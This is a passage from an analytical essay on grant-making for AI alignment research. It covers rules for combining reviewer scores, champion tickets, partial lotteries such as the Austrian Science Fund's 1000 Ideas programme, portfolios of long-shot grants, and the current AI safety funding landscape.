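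The Long-Term Future Fund uses a milder form of advocacy. One manager investigates an application and argues for it, but the managers then vote, so the advocate has to persuade someone else. Under ARM Fund's scoring rule, which sets a threshold of 2.5 for the average score, an advocate who gives the maximum of +5 still needs three colleagues to average about +1.7. If they all give zero, the average is 1.25 and the application fails.

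An advocate for proposal B would only need a good argument that raised the score of 3 to a 5. B's mean would then rise to 6.25, and it would beat A. However, voting favours persuasive managers and does not protect an idea that one person understands but cannot explain to the others in an afternoon.

### Why more reviewers need a higher bar

Rules that rely on the most enthusiastic reviewer tend to overrate proposals. If each score equals a proposal's true merit plus a random error, the errors nearly cancel out in an average of many scores, but the highest score usually includes a large positive error. Adding reviewers makes such an error more likely.

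If reviewers' errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the highest score overstates a proposal's merit by an average of about 1.0 standard deviation of reviewer error with four reviewers and 1.6 with twelve. The last column below shows the minimum a proposal's highest score should reach if the funder wants a true merit of 7 and the standard deviation is 1.5 points.

| Reviewers | Average overestimate, in standard deviations | Highest score needed |
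|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 7.0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 7.8 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 8.5 |
| 8 | 1.42 | 9.1 |
| 12 | 1.63 | 9.4 |

With eight reviewers on a 9-point scale, no score is high enough to serve as a test of enthusiasm, so a funder with a large panel needs a finer scale or a different test. If reviewers share half of the variance in their errors, the overestimate for four reviewers falls to about 0.7 standard deviations. This is not an improvement, because no rule for combining scores, including the mean, can remove an error that every reviewer makes.

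The bias also appears when a funder counts champions instead of scores. In the earlier example, 50 of 1,000 proposals would succeed. Suppose each reviewer independently champions 10% of the successes and 2% of the failures.

| Reviewers per proposal | Successes with at least one champion | Failures with at least one champion | Share that would succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 19 | 21% |
| 4 | 17 | 74 | 19% |
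| 12 | 36 | 204 | 15% |

A bigger panel finds far more of the proposals that would succeed, but its reviewers also champion far more that would fail, and each championed proposal is slightly less likely to succeed. This is the unilateralist's curse within a single funder. Even so, a championed proposal has a 15% chance of success, three times that of a random one.

Two champions are much stronger evidence that a proposal will succeed than one. With four reviewers, only about five of the 1,000 proposals would have two or more champions, and 54% of those would succeed. Proposal B may therefore be more promising than its mean score would indicate, if its two supporters reached their views separately.

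All of this assumes that a reviewer's enthusiasm is evidence of a proposal's merit. Reviewers' excitement did not predict how well projects turned out in the study by Si and colleagues, but the low-scoring grants that NIH staff chose to fund did well. Those staff presumably had specific reasons for their exceptions, so a champion rule should require the champion to give specific reasons too.

### Keep champions honest

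Champion rules are unusually open to favouritism. When scores are averaged, the other reviewers' scores limit how much one reviewer can help a friend, but a reviewer with a golden ticket can get the friend's proposal funded without anyone else's agreement.

Hiding applicants' names helps less in a field as small as alignment. The usual alternative is to make reviewers with a conflict of interest stand aside, but this can exclude the people who know the applicant best. In 2025, two of the six Main Track recommenders at the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, were from MIRI. If both stood aside, a third of the track's recommenders could not support MIRI, which may partly explain why the track gave it so little. A good compromise is to let conflicted reviewers answer factual questions about a proposal but not score or champion it.

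On the other hand, tickets remove one incentive for reviewers to cheat. Carson and colleagues cite an account of NIH reviewers who inflated the scores of projects they liked and marked down competing ones. A reviewer with a ticket can secure funding for a favourite proposal without marking down anyone else's.

A funder that adopts a champion rule should set these limits before the round opens:

- **One ticket per reviewer.** A reviewer who can pick only one proposal has to compare them all, and can choose not to use the ticket.
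- **A cap on the total.** One ticket each can still be far too many. If 800 proposals each need four reviews and each reviewer reads 40 proposals, the funder needs 80 reviewers, so there would be 80 tickets in a round with 60 grants. The funder could let a smaller group hold tickets, or use them only to put a proposal on the shortlist.
- **A written case.** The champion should state the chance of success, what success would be worth, and why the strongest objection is wrong. "This is exciting" should not be enough.
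- **No override of harm or error.** A ticket should not rescue a proposal that a well-supported claim of harm has blocked, or one whose central idea rests on a step that nobody can repair.
- **A name on the record.** The funder should store each champion's name and forecast with the grant, so that it can eventually see whose enthusiasm is worth following.

Most of the rule's benefit comes from the written case, because reviewers who have misread a proposal will often discover their mistake while explaining why the others are wrong.

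### Which rule to use

The choice depends mainly on why the reviewers disagree. If their scores differ because reviewing is noisy, the mean is the best rule, since averaging four independent scores halves the typical error. If they differ because one reviewer knows something the others don't, averaging loses that knowledge. A funder can't tell which is true from scores of 9, 9, 3 and 2 alone, so it should read the reviewers' reasons before applying any rule.

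| Rule | When it fits | Where it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | Conventional projects, and reviewers who use the scale in the same way | A few doubters can sink a proposal with a very large upside |
| Median | Five or more reviewers, when one may be careless or hostile | Scores of 9, 3, 3 and 2 look the same as 3, 3, 3 and 3 |
| Bonus for spread | Breaking ties near the funding line | With few reviewers, it mostly rewards chance |
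| Highest score | Choosing which proposals to read again | The bias grows with the size of the panel |
| Golden ticket | Long shots whose only possible loss is the grant | Favouritism, and too many tickets |
| Vote with an advocate | A small team that knows one another's judgement | Persuasive people win |
| S-process | Several evaluators with different outlooks, and grants that can vary in size | It takes a lot of time, and curves may not match beliefs |

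Most alignment funders should probably award the bulk of their grants by mean score and the rest through a limited number of tickets. The mean handles noise well for ordinary proposals, and the tickets give divided ones a separate route to funding. The S-process is harder to recommend to a small funder, since it suits a donor who can recruit six or more capable people, pay for good software and tolerate a slow round.

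To choose between A and B, the funder should first ask the two sceptics which step of B would fail. If they name the same error and B's supporters cannot answer it, the funder should choose A. If the sceptics only doubt that future AI will resemble what B assumes, one of B's supporters can use a ticket.

### When no reviewer supports the proposal

Suppose a third proposal scores 3, 3, 2 and 2. Its mean and highest score are low, and its reviewers hardly disagree, so it would fail under every rule above. A partial lottery would also exclude it.

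A funder should usually decline a proposal that no reviewer will champion. But if the reviewers all rejected it for the same untested reason, such as a shared belief about how future AI will work, the funder should send it to one more reader who accepts the proposal's premise and has no tie to the applicant. If this reader won't champion it either, the funder should stop seeking reviews. By the earlier figures, each further reader would add up to two percentage points to the chance that a bad idea finds a supporter, so a funder that keeps adding readers will eventually find one.

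A programme officer who has read the proposal closely may also champion it, as the NIH's staff in effect did. The officer should meet the same conditions as any reviewer, including the written case and the limit of one ticket. Funding a proposal that four experts called hopeless implies that they were badly wrong, so the officer should be able to say what they missed.

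## Use a lottery where reviewers cannot rank

Reviewers often agree that more proposals deserve money than the funder can support, but cannot say which of them are best. If no reviewer wants to champion one and no objection is left to investigate, the funder can use a partial lottery to choose among them at random. Several funders have tried this since 2013, and a detailed evaluation of an Austrian programme for high-risk research appeared in April 2026.

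### Three ways to run the draw

*Research funder's handbook* (Bendiscioli, Firpo and colleagues) describes how four funders use partial lotteries. Reviewers always judge the proposals first, but the schemes differ in how much they leave to chance.

- **A draw above a threshold.** Reviewers decide only whether each proposal is good enough, and every one that passes has the same chance. The Health Research Council of New Zealand awards its Explorer Grants this way. So does the British Academy, the UK's national academy for the humanities and social sciences, with its small grants.
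- **A draw among ties.** Reviewers rank the proposals as usual, and lots decide only between those near the funding line that they cannot separate. The Swiss National Science Foundation allows this in all its schemes.
- **A draw beside a panel.** A jury picks its favourites, and a draw then adds up to the same number from the proposals that the jury considered fundable. The Volkswagen Foundation in Germany did this from 2017 to 2020, and the Austrian Science Fund (FWF) still does.

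### How the Austrian programme chooses

The Austrian Science Fund launched its 1000 Ideas programme in 2019 to support radically new basic research in any field. Its grants have ranged from €74,000 to about €190,000 and last up to two years. Each lead researcher must already hold at least a half-time post, and the grants do not pay for PhD students, so that a failed project is less likely to end a career.

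The selection takes about five months:

1. Applicants describe the idea in at most seven pages without revealing who they are. Staff reject applications that break the formal rules.
2. Two members of the fund's board, all Austrian researchers, score each proposal from 1 to 5 for its potential to transform a field and for the suitability of its approach.
3. Proposals that average about 4 or more go to two members of an international jury. A juror may also pick up any of the others, including those that divided the board members, but doesn't have to.
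4. The jury meets, decides which proposals are worth funding, and names some to fund outright.
5. The board draws a similar number from the rest of the fundable pool, currently using sealed letters.

In the first call, 306 proposals reached the board, 122 went on to the jury, and the jury judged 43 fundable. It picked 12, and the board drew another 12 by lot from the remaining 31. Successful applicants do not learn whether the jury or the draw chose them. Over five calls, 107 of 1,135 applications (about 9%) received grants.

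Hiding applicants' names does not always conceal who they are. One reviewer, who works in a field where only seven other people could do the same work, had twice guessed an applicant's identity and was right once.

### What changed in the researchers' publications

The fund commissioned the consultancy Technopolis to evaluate the programme. *Process and Impact Evaluation of FWF's 1000 Ideas program* (Vingre, Machado and colleagues, 2026) compared successful applicants with unsuccessful ones and with winners of the fund's main grants for individual projects, which are usually larger and last four years. It examined how each group's publications changed from the three years before the funding decision to the three years after.

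This method removes lasting differences between the groups, so it provides the evaluation's best evidence about cause and effect. But it cannot rule out that the successful applicants were about to change direction anyway. It also covers everything a researcher published, not just papers from the project.

Winning a grant had no clear effect on average citations, but winners' papers began to draw on a wider mix of fields than those of unsuccessful applicants, by about a sixth of a standard deviation. Vingre and colleagues attribute this to the funding. They may be right, but they tested six outcomes, and with six independent tests there is about a 26% chance that at least one would pass the usual 5% significance threshold by luck. The increase was also only borderline significant when they compared the programme with the main grants.

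They also measured how much citation results varied, since high-risk funding should produce more failures and more large successes. The table gives the standard deviation of researchers' citation scores after the decision, adjusted for field and each researcher's usual level.

| | Main grants | 1000 Ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Funded | 2.45 | 3.01 |
| Not funded | 2.52 | 2.97 |

Most of the wider spread in 1000 Ideas probably reflects who applies. Unsuccessful applicants to the programme varied almost as much as successful ones, and about four-fifths of the gap between the two programmes was also present among unfunded applicants. Vingre and colleagues instead attribute the wider spread to the programme's funding, because the difference between the programmes was statistically significant only among funded researchers.

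### Whether the draw favoured unusual researchers

In their evaluation, Vingre and colleagues estimated how an applicant's earlier papers affected the chance of funding, both for proposals in the draw and for those decided without it. The figures are percentage-point changes in that chance for each standard deviation of a trait.

| Trait of the applicant's earlier papers | Decided without the draw | Decided by the draw |
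|---|---|---|
| More citations | −0.2 | −15.8 |
| A more unusual mix of fields | −2.0 | +10.5 |
| More disruptive of earlier work | −0.4 | +52.6 |

Vingre and colleagues conclude in *Funding high-risk research* that the lottery makes decisions depend less on past citations and more on novelty. The table does not support this. Without the draw, past citations made almost no difference, as expected when reviewers cannot see who is applying. A fair draw gives every proposal in the pool the same chance, so it cannot favour any trait. The large figures in the last column must come from chance in a small pool or from a problem in the data. Vingre and colleagues call these results indicative because so few proposals entered the draw.

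A draw can only remove a preference that the jury would otherwise have applied to the same proposals. There may have been a small one, since applicants with a more unusual mix of fields did slightly worse when people decided. Their success rate was two percentage points lower, which is roughly a fifth of the overall rate of about 9%.

### What the grantees reported

The other main findings come from a survey that 62% of the grantees answered. Of these, 21% said they had met a failure, such as a main approach or hypothesis that did not hold up, 34% said they had not, and 45% said their project was still running. The failure rate among those who answered yes or no was therefore about 38%. This suggests the projects were uncertain, but the evaluation gives no failure rate for the main grants, so nobody can say whether 38% is unusually high.

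More than half of the grantees (56%) said their project would not have happened without the programme, though they have an obvious reason to say so. Among unsuccessful applicants, only 37% said they would drop the idea. The rest had reapplied, planned to reapply or would look for money elsewhere.

The claim about follow-on funding needs the most caution. The Austrian Science Fund spent €16.32 million on the programme, and its reporting system lists €47.5 million in later grants, or almost three euros for each euro spent. But in the survey, the 12 grantees who had already secured more money reported a total of about €6.2 million. If the grantees who did not answer had raised money at the same rate, the total would be about €10 million, or 60 cents per euro.

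Vingre and colleagues suggest that the reporting system includes large collaborative grants that are only partly connected to the original project. Neither figure measures the programme's effect, because the evaluation does not include how much the unsuccessful applicants raised.

The cleanest test would compare the later work of applicants who won the draw with that of applicants who lost, since the two groups differ only by chance. The evaluation does not include that comparison, presumably because there were too few applicants in the draw.

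### The British, Swiss, German and New Zealand schemes

The British Academy began its trial of partial randomisation in 2022, with grants of up to £10,000. According to the British Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025), about 60% of applications pass the quality threshold in each round. Applications rose from around 600 to more than 1,100. In the 2025–26 round, the Academy made 244 awards from over 1,200 applications. If 60% passed again, each application in the draw had about a one in three chance of an award.

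Asian and Asian British researchers' share of awards rose from 11% to 17%. Their share of applications also rose by six percentage points, from 13% to 19%, so the main change was in who applied. Thomas, Barnett and Emond (2025), in *Did the switch to using partial randomisation at The British Academy change*, used the Academy's fellowship schemes for comparison and estimated that the switch brought in about 500 extra applicants a year. The Academy has extended the trial to 2028, partly because it needs more time to see what the research achieves.

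The other three funders mostly measured how people felt about the draw.

| Scheme | What the draw decided | What the funder found |
|---|---|---|
| Swiss fellowships for postdoctoral researchers | 12 of 296 proposals in the 2019 pilot | Applicants generally accepted it, and their numbers did not rise |
| Volkswagen Foundation grants for bold ideas | Up to half of each round's grants | In early surveys of grantees, 84% thought it encouraged risky proposals and 56% worried about lower quality |
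| New Zealand Explorer Grants | Every grant, among proposals that passed | 63% of applicants surveyed found it acceptable, and 75% spent no less time on their application |

The Volkswagen Foundation did not survey the applicants it turned down. In New Zealand, few applicants responded to the survey and most of those who did had won grants, so actual support for the lottery may be lower than the survey found.

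### Proposals that never reach the draw

None of these lotteries helps a proposal that reviewers think will fail. In New Zealand, a majority of reviewers must agree that a project is viable before it can enter the draw. In the first Austrian call, 263 of the 306 proposals the board assessed were never judged fundable, so the draw could not have helped them.

The Austrian reviewers try to leave room for risk. One board member said the programme funds an idea "despite it being risky", because the payoff is large. But reviewers also reject ideas they consider incoherent, and they told the evaluators that these are hard to tell from bold ones. They said they found unfamiliar ideas more exciting and judged proposals close to their own work more critically. The medical school experiment found the same pattern.

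A partial lottery stops reviewers from choosing among acceptable proposals but does not change what they consider acceptable. After the first Austrian call, the jury thought the applications themselves were "too safe".

### A lottery for implausible proposals

A funder could hold a second lottery for proposals that reviewers rejected. To enter, a proposal would need an important aim, a capable team, and no serious objection from reviewers except that its central idea was unlikely to work. The funder would exclude proposals that face an unanswered claim of serious harm or contain an error that nobody can fix. It would set the number of grants in advance and allow one entry per applicant.

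Such a lottery could fund an idea that no reviewer would champion. This matters most when all the reviewers share an assumption about future AI that may be wrong. The lottery might also persuade researchers to submit strange ideas they now keep to themselves. Random funding is also a way to measure how many successful projects reviewers would have missed.

The main argument against a lottery among implausible proposals is its cost. In the earlier example, 2.9% of the proposals that reviewers called implausible would have succeeded, compared with 9.5% of the rest. At £450,000 per grant, a draw among the implausible proposals would cost about £15.4 million per success, while a draw among the others would cost about £4.7 million. Funding the implausible proposals is the better use of money only if their successes are worth, on average, more than 3.3 times as much as the others'. They may be,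 but the funder needs a reason to think so, and choosing proposals at random doesn't provide one.

A single draw that gives plausible proposals more tickets would not solve the problem. There are more than twice as many implausible proposals as plausible ones, so even if each plausible proposal had three tickets and each implausible one had one, the implausible ones would win 42% of the grants.

Drawing lots is also worse than using even weak evidence. In the earlier example of a champion rule, between 15% and 21% of championed proposals would succeed, depending on panel size. A funder should therefore look for a champion with specific reasons before it draws lots among proposals that everyone doubts.

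A cheaper option is to use the lottery to give some rejected proposals a place on the shortlist and a full review. The Alignment Project rejected most proposals on the basis of about 1,200 words. If a full review costs £3,000 and the same 2.9% of proposals would succeed if funded, the funder would spend about £100,000 on reviews for each of those it shortlisted. The new reviewers might still reject it, but they would have a full plan to read and could ask the applicant to answer the first reviewers' objection.

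### Unfairness, wasted information and extra applications

Many applicants think a draw is unfair because it ignores merit. In the Austrian surveys, 81% of grantees but 57% of unsuccessful applicants considered a draw acceptable for the 1000 Ideas programme. Half of the unsuccessful applicants thought a draw increased the risk of funding poor projects.

Davies and Ingram, in *Sceptics and champions*, describe a small trial at the University of Leeds in which six proposals entered a draw for one grant. Of the 12 applicants who answered their questions, three said the draw had put them off. One was frustrated that a proposal with a lower score could win.

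That complaint is reasonable when a funder draws among all proposals above a low threshold, because some of them are better than others. It is much weaker when the funder draws only among nearly tied proposals. Reviewers' choices between those already depend partly on luck, such as who sat on the panel, and a draw at least gives each applicant the same chance.

A badly designed draw can also be unfair. The Leeds organisers planned to repeat theirs if the result favoured a privileged group. A funder that can reject a result it dislikes is no longer leaving the choice to chance. If it wants a balance between fields or career stages, it should set the number of places for each before the draw.

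A second objection is that a lottery ignores information in reviewers' scores. How much is lost depends on the type of lottery and on how well scores predict value. Suppose 100 proposals compete for 30 grants, and scores and values follow a bell curve. The table shows how many standard deviations above the average of all 100 proposals the average value of the funded projects would be.

| Rule | Scores correlate 0.8 with value | Scores correlate 0.2 with value |
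|---|---|---|
| Fund the top 30 | 0.93 | 0.23 |
| Fund the top 24 and draw 6 from the next 14 | 0.91 | 0.23 |
| Fund the top 15 and draw 15 from the next 45 | 0.76 | 0.19 |
| Draw 30 from the top 60 | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| Draw 30 from all 100 | 0 | 0 |

A draw among near-ties loses almost nothing in either case. A draw among the top 60 loses nearly half of what the scores could add, which is a large loss if reviewers are good and a small one if they are not. The correlation of 0.16 that Si and colleagues found for human ideas is close to the one assumed in the last column.

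The bell curve probably makes wide draws look better than they are for a funder seeking hits. Among NIH grants, scores best predicted the rarest successes, which were concentrated among the top-scored grants. Davies and Ingram also quote a review for UKRI, the UK's public research funder, which found that panels reliably identify the best and worst applications but tend to judge arbitrarily in the "upper-midfield". Both findings favour funding the top proposals outright.

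The third objection is that lotteries attract more applications, as happened at the British Academy. With 70% more applications, reviewers' total work stays the same only if each review takes about 41% less time. A simple pass-or-fail judgement might save that much, but a full review with a draw at the end would not. But the extra applicants may bring better or more varied ideas. A funder that wants to avoid the increase can keep the draw small. Applications did not increase in the Swiss pilot, which sent only 4% of proposals to the draw.

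### When an alignment funder should draw lots

A draw suits an alignment funder when it has more fundable proposals than money, the grants are fairly small and similar in size, and reviewers cannot give a reason to prefer one over another. A draw would be a poor way to award something like Resolution's $160 million, because a grant that large depends heavily on who will run the organisation. It is also unnecessary if the funder can afford nearly everything that passes review.

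For an illustration, suppose a funder has £13.5 million for 30 grants of £450,000 each, and 800 teams apply.

1. **Set the rules.** Before the call opens, the funder publishes when it will use a draw and how. The FWF has promised to set such criteria in advance for 1000 Ideas and to report afterwards on how it used them.
2. **Make the shortlist.** Two readers score each short application, and the best 90 go through. The funder draws another ten from those that the readers rejected only because the central idea looked unlikely to work. At £3,000 per full review, these second hearings cost £30,000, or about 0.2% of the budget.
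3. **Review the full proposals.** A separate reviewer checks all 100 for harm, and applicants answer the main objections. Four reviewers then score each proposal from 1 to 9, and the funder makes any correction for novelty.
4. **Find the near-ties.** Suppose 24 proposals average above 6.9, 14 are between 6.4 and 6.9, and 62 are lower. The funder pays for the 24, which leaves six grants for the 14, apart from any that it has set aside for champions.
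5. **Draw once.** A member of staff with no part in the reviews puts the 14 in random order in front of a witness. The first six win, and the others become reserves in that order in case a winner drops out.

The width of the middle group depends on how noisy the scores are. If each reviewer's score is typically off by 1.5 points, the average of four is off by about 0.75. With scores as spread out as these, if two proposals are half a point apart, there is only about a 65% chance that a much larger panel would prefer the higher-scoring one. The Swiss foundation applies this idea more formally, using a statistical model to estimate a range for each proposal and identify those too close to separate.

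The draw would do little to raise the number of hits in this round, but it would spare the panel from arguing over 14 similar proposals and keep personal preferences from deciding among them. A second hearing gives the ten implausible proposals a better, though still slight, chance. If 2.9% of such proposals would succeed with funding, the ten hearings would include an average of 0.29 potential successes per round, or about two every seven rounds.

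The funder should write to the eight teams that lost the draw and tell them that their proposals were good enough to fund. In Austria, fundable proposals that lose the draw receive about half a page of feedback and, unlike other rejected proposals, may enter the next call. An alignment team could also show the letter to another funder as evidence that its idea was not rejected on merit.

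## Decide how much of the portfolio to put on long shots

A funder who accepts that one doubtful proposal deserves a grant still has to decide how many such grants to make. Judging proposals one at a time isn't enough, because the value of a long shot depends on what else the funder supports and on whether those projects would fail for the same reason.

### When a second success adds less than the first

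Suppose ten projects each look for a different kind of security flaw in AI systems, and each flaw they find adds to the total good done. The funder can then judge each grant by its own chance of success and value. The expected total is the same whether or not the projects tend to fail together.

Now suppose the projects are ten ways of giving a highly capable AI goals that people would endorse. Once one of them works, a second success adds much less. The funder mainly wants at least one success, so it should avoid ten grants that would all fail for the same reason.

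This second case differs from venture capital, where returns add up even though one company may earn more than all the others together. The investor can therefore choose the bets with the highest expected value. The funder gains from varying its bets only when one success makes the next less valuable.

Some projects may also help each other. Resolution expresses the hope that partial success in one field can fill gaps left by partial success in another. For instance, learning theory might show when in training to intervene, while methods for supervising AI might show which behaviour to aim for. If so, a long shot may be worth less alone than alongside related work.

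### Ten grants that share a premise

Suppose ten grants all assume that safety techniques that work on today's models will also work on far more capable ones. This premise has a 50% chance of being true. If it is, each project independently has a 20% chance of success, and if it isn't, they all fail. Each grant therefore has a 10% chance overall, and the chance of at least one success is

0.5 × (1 − 0.8¹⁰) = 44.6%.

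Ten grants that each have a 10% chance of success and share no premise would produce at least one success 65.1% of the time. The expected number of successes is one whether or not the grants share a premise.

The funder now replaces two of the ten with long shots that do not depend on the premise or on each other. If each long shot has a chance *p*, the chance of at least one success becomes

1 − (1 − *p*)² × [1 − 0.5 × (1 − 0.8⁸)].

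| Chance of each long shot | Chance of at least one success | Expected number of successes |
|---|---|---|
| No long shots | 44.6% | 1.00 |
| 1% | 42.8% | 0.82 |
| 2.6% | 44.6% | 0.85 |
| 5% | 47.3% | 0.90 |
| 10% | 52.7% | 1.00 |

Each long shot needs only a 2.6% chance of success to break even, although each grant it replaces had a 10% chance. The eight remaining grants have a 41.6% chance of producing at least one success. The two dropped grants would have raised that by only three percentage points, because they would have helped only if the premise was true and the other eight all failed. The long shots can also succeed when the premise is false.

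The 2.9% estimated earlier for a proposal that reviewers call implausible is just above the break-even point. Funding two such proposals would raise the chance of a success to 44.9%, which is hardly an improvement.

The calculation assumes that only the first success counts. If later successes have some value, the long shots need a better chance:

| Value of each later success, compared with the first | Break-even chance for each long shot |
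|---|---|
| None | 2.6% |
| One tenth | 3.8% |
| Half | 7.4% |
| The same | 10% |

### How long shots fail and what they cost

The break-even chance also depends on how the two long shots are related to the other grants and to each other. The next table again assumes that only the first success counts.

| The two long shots | Break-even chance for each |
|---|---|
| Can succeed only if the shared premise is false | 1.5% |
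| Are independent of everything else | 2.6% |
| Always succeed or fail together | 5.2% |
| Depend on the same premise as the other grants | 10% |
| Are independent, but each costs half as much as an ordinary grant | 1.2% |
| Are independent, but each costs twice as much | 6.3% |
| Are independent, but each costs three times as much | 11.4% |

A strange proposal can fail for the same reason as the conventional grants. For example, an unfamiliar training method may still depend on results from today's models carrying over to later ones. If they don't, it would fail along with the conventional grants. The funder should ask what single discovery would make both fail.

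Researchers have disagreed for years about whether a model that learns good behaviour will keep it as the model grows more capable. Geoffrey Irving, Resolution's chief scientist, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that he and Dario Amodei argued about this when both worked at OpenAI. Amodei thought the good behaviour would last. Irving expected some kind of break once AI passed human ability, where nobody has data.

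Irving's doubts come partly from Sparrow, a DeepMind model that was fairly good at avoiding racism in factual answers. After some training on poetry, it would readily write racist poems. Irving accepts that stronger models may generalise better, but thinks companies rely on this too much. If he is right, many experimental safety projects could fail together.

Putting many bets inside one organisation can also make them more likely to fail together. Resolution plans to give its research directors considerable freedom over their own areas, which should help. But the directors will share a chief scientist, tools for automating research and, at first, a single funder.

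### Hits-based giving and the Helena grant

The best-known defence of funding long shots is the argument for hits-based giving, which means accepting many failures for the sake of a few very large successes. In *Hits-based giving*, Karnofsky (2016) wrote that Open Philanthropy would support work with a more than 90% chance of failure, as long as its expected value was high enough. He rated a $1 million grant that would certainly prevent 500 early deaths as equal to one with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000.

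Karnofsky argued that philanthropists are well suited to such bets because they do not need to make a profit or justify their work to a wide audience. He also cited the Rockefeller Foundation's support for farming research, which helped start the Green Revolution and greatly increased harvests in poor countries, and Katharine McCormick's funding of crucial early research on the contraceptive pill.

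He therefore rejected several common requirements, including strong evidence, a high chance of success and agreement among experts. He did not expect staff to be able to justify every grant fully in writing. But he thought it would be a bad sign if no experts at all agreed with the funder. In his ideal case, a staff member who knew the field deeply would be excited by an unusual idea and already have thought through the objections.

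A funder can't work out from this how many long shots to support. Karnofsky had no basic preference for risky grants over safe ones. A funder also can't use his historical examples to estimate how often such bets succeed, because he chose them for their success. *How many hits does hits-based giving get* proposed a study of that question.

Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving*, the current version of the policy, is more cautious. It acknowledges that the organisation's estimates are probably too optimistic more often than too pessimistic, which it treats as a practical reason to favour safer grants. It also rules out projects when staff aren't sure what success would look like. It lists work on gene drives, which spread altered genes through mosquito populations, among the organisation's disappointments. That work has advanced the science but not yet saved lives from malaria.

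Optimism is especially harmful when probabilities are small. If a funder thinks two long shots have a 5% chance each when the true chance is 1%, it will expect to gain 2.7 percentage points in the ten-grant example but will lose 1.9.

A November 2022 grant shows how funders can use the policy as an excuse. Open Philanthropy gave $500,000 to Helena, an organisation that did some work on health policy. *Questions about OP grant to Helena* asked for more information. The staff member who had investigated the grant replied that he had spoken to references about Helena's claims, considered similar concerns, and found enough of a case for a hits-based bet.

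One critic accepted that this might excuse a lack of experience, but argued that a funder must still have specific reasons to expect a very large effect. Helena's field was important, but other groups worked in it too. Another critic asked Open Philanthropy to say what the hit would be and why Helena was well placed to achieve it. Defenders replied that foundations seldom publish such reasons and that Open Philanthropy was more open than most. Some reasons may need to stay private, but a funder can still write them down for its own use.

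The critics were right that hits-based giving requires specific reasons for backing a long shot. In the ten-grant example, a long shot with a 5% chance of success improves the portfolio, but one with a 1% chance makes it worse. The funder can't tell which it has without such reasons.

About six months later, another commenter praised Helena's recent work and said it basically justified the grant. The commenter added that a failure would have been only weak evidence against a hits-based grant, while a success strongly supports it. That standard is too generous to the funder, because it is easy to find a hit afterwards when nobody has said in advance what would count as one.

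### Who funds AI safety

A funder also needs to know what others support, because the whole field may rely on the same premise. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists 13 funders, with best guesses at what they gave in 2025 and will give in 2026.

| Funder | 2025, $ million | Expected in 2026, $ million |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI | 0 | 250 |
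| Longview Philanthropy, which mainly advises large donors | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation, which pools money from several donors | Not listed | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 |
| Five smaller funders | 17 | 53 |
| Total | 566 | 1,852 |

Coefficient Giving accounts for 72% of the 2025 total and 54% of the 2026 total. These shares are approximate because the totals count some money twice, when funders give to each other, and include some money that goes to other causes. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) estimates that about $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's $34 million went to AI. The OpenAI Foundation had not published a list of its AI safety grants by November 2026.

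For technical AI safety, security and field building alone, Coefficient Giving's commitments rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, and it expected them to pass $1 billion in 2026 (*We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, 2026).

The money comes from fewer people than the table suggests. Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna provide most of Coefficient Giving's funds. Moskovitz also agreed to pay $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its 2026 main round, and Jaan Tallinn agreed to pay the rest. Both men also support Lightcone Commons. But different people evaluate proposals at each organisation, so the organisations' judgements probably vary more than their sources of money.

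Small funders can start projects that larger funders later expand. In August 2023 four people gave $143,000 through Manifund to launch Timaeus, a group that uses mathematics to study how neural networks learn. Timaeus later merged with Resolution, which won the $160 million grant. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) presents this as evidence that its programme works. The case shows that an early grant can help a group attract much more money, but no one has yet shown that the research can make advanced AI safe.

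### How much goes to theory

The large funders' totals do not separate experimental work from theory, so the split between them is only roughly known. In 2024, 68% of Open Philanthropy's $28 million in recorded technical grants went to evaluations and benchmarks, according to an analysis cited in Longterm Wiki's *All Source Checks* (2026).

The 2025 call also favoured experiments. Open Philanthropy marked eight of the 21 areas as favourites. Seven were experimental, and the eighth, estimating rare misbehaviour from a model's internal structure, combined theory and experiment. The theoretical study of why models generalise well or badly was eligible but not a favourite. Open Philanthropy held conceptual research on the risks of powerful AI to the same high standard as new moonshots.

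In 2026 much more money became available for theory. Besides the grant to Resolution, Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for an institute that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is founding to draw leading mathematicians into AI safety. The two grants equal about 17% of Coefficient Giving's expected $1 billion, though Resolution will also run experiments. Over the same period, its staff recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which is known for experiments on controlling AI that may be untrustworthy, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI's data and benchmarks.

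Researchers with other theoretical ideas have smaller sources of funding. The Corrigibility Research Fund supports work on AI that lets people correct it. In its first round it gave $132,000 to eight of more than 100 applicants, and it has since paid $75,000 in prizes for existing work. ILIAD, which funds foundational alignment research, doesn't publish the size of its grants.

*An Opinionated Review of Many AI Safety Funders (with recommendations)* accuses Open Philanthropy of relying on credentials and other visible signs of quality. It argues that too much money goes to academics whose methods cannot work on superintelligence, and that Open Philanthropy should hire people who can judge conceptual research on its merits. Some critics add that funders are counting on future AI to help solve alignment, and that without better theory people will not know what to ask it or whether to trust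 its answers.

Resolution makes a related complaint that safety research at the AI companies has "collapsed into too few total bets", most of them purely empirical. Irving thinks the companies neglect theory partly because experiments have worked so well for making AI more capable. Neither he nor the review's author is a neutral judge, since Irving now runs an organisation that depends on funding for theory and the review's author has helped several projects raise funds.

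Funders can reasonably prefer experiments to theory. Open Philanthropy expected near-human-level AI to arrive before superintelligence, and thought researchers could learn how such AI might fail by provoking similar failures in current models. It also chose areas its evaluators knew. A funder that cannot tell good theory from bad would probably waste much of what it spent on theory. Coefficient Giving says staff time is now the main limit on its work, and that it will keep turning down good proposals so that it can concentrate on its most important bets.

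A funder's lack of expertise explains its choices, but the funder can fix this by hiring specialists or giving them money to distribute. Suitable people are scarce, however, according to the review. Resolution's grant includes a small budget for supporting other researchers, which may help, though Resolution could favour work that resembles its own.

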